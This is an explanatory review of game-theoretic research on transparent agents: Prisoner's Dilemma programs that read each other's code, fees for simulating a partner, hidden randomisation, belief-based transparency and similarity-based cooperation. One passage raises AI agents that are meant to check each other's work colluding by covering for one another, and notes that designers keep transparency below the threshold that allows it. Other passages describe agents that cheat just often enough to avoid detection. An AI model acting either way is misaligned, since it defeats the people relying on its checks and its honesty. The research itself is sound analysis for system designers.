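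The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is not a generalized trust game, because a straightforward maximizer would exploit a player who visibly committed to cooperating. A player in this game therefore has to reveal a conditional rule, not just a single move.

An agent that wants to be trusted can lower its partner's cost of checking it by writing simpler code or by paying part of that cost. It probably can't lower the cost to zero. According to *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, a partner who receives a subsidy for checking will be tempted to check less thoroughly and keep some of the money.

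### Cooperation that depends on a secret

In some games, cooperation works only because one player can't predict the other. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of two people who start a business together. It succeeds, and each gets 100 points. The second founder puts her share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. The first founder can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives him 200 points and her −10. A wrong guess sends him to jail, which gives him −999 and her 123. (The paper attaches a reference on schadenfreude to that last payoff.)

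There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he is unlikely to guess hers. He leaves the account alone, and they each get 100 points. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, so they each miss out on the 100 points. Knowing the password is worth 100 points to him, so a fee of more than 100 points for simulating her choice would deter him from doing so.

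The founders would be better off if checking were impossible, whereas Alice and Bobble needed it. Kovařík and colleagues combine the two problems in a game where checking must take some effort, but not so much that it is never worthwhile. Alice decides whether to play with Bob, and either can walk away with 0 points. If they play, Bob chooses between the joint business and a guessing game. In the guessing game, Alice has to name the number Bob is thinking of. There are so many possible numbers that she will almost certainly lose 150 points to him unless she has simulated him, in which case she wins 150. In the joint business, she can cooperate or use a simulation to steal from him.

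Let *g* be the probability that Bob chooses the rigged game and *k* the fee. If Alice trusts him blindly, her average payoff is

$$100(1-g) - 150g$$

and if she checks, she wins the guessing game or steals the money, so it is

$$200(1-g) + 150g - k$$

The two are equal when *g* = (*k* − 100)/200. Bob in turn must be indifferent between his two choices. If Alice checks with probability *s*, this requires

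$$100(1-s) - 10s = 150(1-s) - 150s$$

which makes *s* 5/19, or about 26 percent.

| Fee | How often Bob chooses the rigged game | How often Alice checks | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bob walks away | – | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.5% | 26% | 98.75 | 71 |
| 140 | 20% | 26% | 50 | 71 |
| Above 180 | Alice walks away | Never | 0 | 0 |

(Kovařík and colleagues print a rate of 1 in 400 for the rigged game at a fee of 101, but their payoffs give 1 in 200. They also have Alice checking 25 percent of the time and Bob averaging 75, which would be right if a robbed Bob got 0 instead of −10.)

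If the fee is below 100, Bob can't expect to gain anything. If he always played, Alice would always check, and he would lose points whichever game he chose. At a fee of 101, it isn't worthwhile for Alice to check just to steal, but it is if there is also a small risk that Bob has chosen the rigged game. She still steals from him in about a quarter of their games, because she must decide whether to check before she knows his choice.

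Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether checking helps both players in a game is computationally hard in general. The problem is easy when the fee is low and no two payoffs are equal.

### Revealing the rule but not its random choices

The founders' problem has a better solution than a high fee. The second founder could let her partner read the program that chooses the password without letting him predict its random choice. He would learn that every password is equally likely, which would not help him steal, and he could confirm that the program has no hidden instruction to cheat him. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves that this kind of check can do more for the players' combined welfare when cooperation depends on privacy.

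An exploiter can gain by seeing a rule's random choice as well as its probabilities. If a robot playing rock-paper-scissors picks each move with probability one third, an opponent who knows only the probabilities can't do better than chance, but one who can predict the robot's actual move wins every time.

But secret random choices also help a dishonest agent avoid detection. In the paper's trust game, Bob offers to invest Alice's money through a robot. If she trusts it and it cooperates, they each gain $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains it. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's probability of cooperating. As with the AI assistant, she would trust a robot that sometimes defects, so Bob can lower this probability to 83.3 percent, where she gains nothing on average by trusting it. Neither trusting the robot nor walking away would then recover her fee, so she has no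 reason to pay for the check, and the only equilibrium is for her to decline Bob's offer.

Alice can limit this shaving if she has a safer way to trust the robot. Suppose she can secretly keep her money somewhere more secure, so that each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. She switches to this partial trust if the robot cooperates less than 88.2 percent of the time. That is worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to go below 88.2 percent. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob uses the 88.2 percent robot 92 percent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 percent. Alice checks 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts the robot partially without checking. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200, when both would otherwise have had nothing.

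With this kind of disclosure, an honest partner learns how reliable the agent is but not what it will do this time. An exploiter learns the same, so it can't steal a password or win at rock-paper-scissors. But the agent won't be completely reliable, because it will cheat as often as it can without losing its partner's trust. The partner may then have no reason to check, unless it can respond by trusting the agent less.

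### Beliefs in place of code

An agent can also hide part of its rule. To study this, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a list of possible partners, with a probability for each, instead of its partner's code. They used the same eight programs and payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their simulations with full transparency.

| Program | When it cooperates if it can read its partner's code |
|---|---|
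| Unconditional cooperator | Always |
| Constant defector | Never |
| TitForTatBot | The partner would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator |
| DBot | The partner would defect against a constant defector |
| OBot | The partner would cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector |
| EBot | The partner would defect against a constant defector, but cooperate with an unconditional cooperator or, failing that, with EBot's model of itself |
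| DupocBot | It can prove that the partner will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | It can't prove that the partner will defect against it |

The list always gives the highest probability to programs that resemble the actual partner. If a program's distance from the actual partner is *d*, its probability is proportional to

$$e^{-d/T}$$

where a higher *T* makes the belief vaguer. Duclaux and colleagues measured distance in two ways. The behavioral measure counts how many of the eight programs the two treat differently. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

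Each program then applies its usual rule to every partner on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold that Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. Suppose DupocBot meets a copy of itself, with the behavioral measure and *T* set to 1. It assigns a probability of 67 percent to its partner being DupocBot, 9 percent each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and about 6 percent to the other four together. It can prove that DupocBot, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator would cooperate with it, and their probabilities add up to 77 percent. So it cooperates if its caution is 0.7 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

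DupocBot is no longer safe from exploitation, because its proofs are now about the programs on the list rather than its actual partner. Suppose the list assigns a 75 percent probability to an unconditional cooperator and 25 percent to a constant defector, and the partner is the defector. With a caution of 0.7, DupocBot cooperates and loses a point, while the defector gets 3.

A caution of one third, the probability of a partner cooperating above which cooperation beats mutual defection with these payoffs, is too low if the list gives every program the same probability. The three programs that DupocBot can trust then have a combined probability of 37.5 percent, so DupocBot would cooperate with everyone, and players who knew this would all defect. A caution of 1 is safe as long as the actual partner is on the list, but it rules out cooperation whenever there is any doubt.

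To compare the two distance measures, Duclaux and colleagues calculated each signal's transparency level, the fraction of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes on average. A level of 0 means the signal removes none of it, and 1 means it identifies the partner. With eight equally likely programs, a level of 0.5 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three. The example with *T* set to 1 has a level of about 0.54. They tested levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each level, they calculated the equilibria and ran simulations of populations in which more successful programs spread. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

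| Caution | Behavioral measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of the behavioral measure, where CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot kept displacing one another and about a fifth of encounters were mutually cooperative. The change at the threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioral measure, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a level of 0.47, but every population cooperates fully at 0.48.

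The sharp thresholds in the table assume that DupocBot can't find a short enough proof that DBot and EBot cooperate with it. Both would cooperate, but whether DupocBot can prove this is the open problem about proof lengths mentioned earlier. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but more cautious programs can also cooperate in some separate ranges at low transparency. The programs also all come from a list of eight that everyone knows. If an exploiter could write a new program with the same signal as a cooperator, it could deviate without being detected, which would rule out cooperation altogether.

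A designer may not always want more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work, where cooperating would mean covering for each other. The designer of such a system would want to keep transparency between the agents below the threshold.

### Revealing only similarity

Two agents can cooperate even if each learns only how similar their rules are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied agents that see a single number measuring how different they are. This number might come from a mediator or from knowing that both agents share a code base.

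In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. A player scores 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the number never exceeds 1 and they always cooperate.

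Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so this player defects when its noise is above 0.8, which is 20 percent of the time. Its partner defects when its own noise is above 0.9, which is 10 percent of the time. Defecting always gains a player 1 point, and a partner's defection always takes away 3. The player therefore gains 0.2 points and loses 0.3 on average, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

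This balance is sensitive to the payoff for exploitation. With the 5 points used elsewhere, the same change would raise the player's average from 3 to 3.08, so full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. To sustain full cooperation in that game, players would need a signal that reacts more sharply to differences.

A partner learns very little from such a number, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain every outcome they could sustain by reading each other's full code. An exploiter learns equally little, so it can't search the rule for a weakness, and any change it makes to defect may show up as a difference.

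Revealing less can also make it easier to settle on a fair outcome. Full transparency allows many equilibria, some of them worse for both players than the original game's. The best equilibria based on similarity give both players the same payoff under certain conditions on the game and the similarity measure, including that the players have symmetric roles and that no rule looks more similar to an agent's own than an exact copy does. The proof relies on the fact that a player who earns less than its partner could copy the partner's rule.

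Two agents that are both willing to cooperate but are built differently will see a large difference and defect, much as two versions of CliqueBot do, though a noisy threshold still allows cooperation despite small differences. Whether the arrangement works also depends on who chooses the measure of similarity. If the measure compares style or wording more closely than behavior, an exploiter can score as similar by mimicry.

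### Can transparent agents learn to cooperate?

Learning agents may fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Hutter tested this in 2020 with agents that could read each other's rules. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the agents used programs with the structure of Oesterheld's simulating program, so learning only had to adjust a few numbers. The agents settled on cooperation when they learned with LOLA or a related opponent-shaping method called SOS, but not when each simply learned its best response to the other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the study only for the failure, which was specific to best-response learning.

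An agent does best by cooperating with similar agents when its partner does the same. But against a partner who hasn't yet learned to respond to similarity, it does best by defecting, so neither agent has a reason to learn the cooperative rule first.

Oesterheld and colleagues found the same problem when they trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. In 26 runs of ordinary best-response learning, the networks generally ended in mutual defection and averaged −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate with similar partners and defect against different ones. After the networks learned against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative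 equilibrium, and all 28 averaged about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but less after the second. LOLA could also produce this kind of cooperation, though less reliably.

Language models that write programs don't have to discover conditional cooperation by chance, because strategies like tit for tat are common in their training data. But the versions of tit for tat that emerged in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's contests rely on a partner's past moves, so the contests are weak evidence that language models could learn to cooperate in a single game, where they can rely only on reading the partner's rule.
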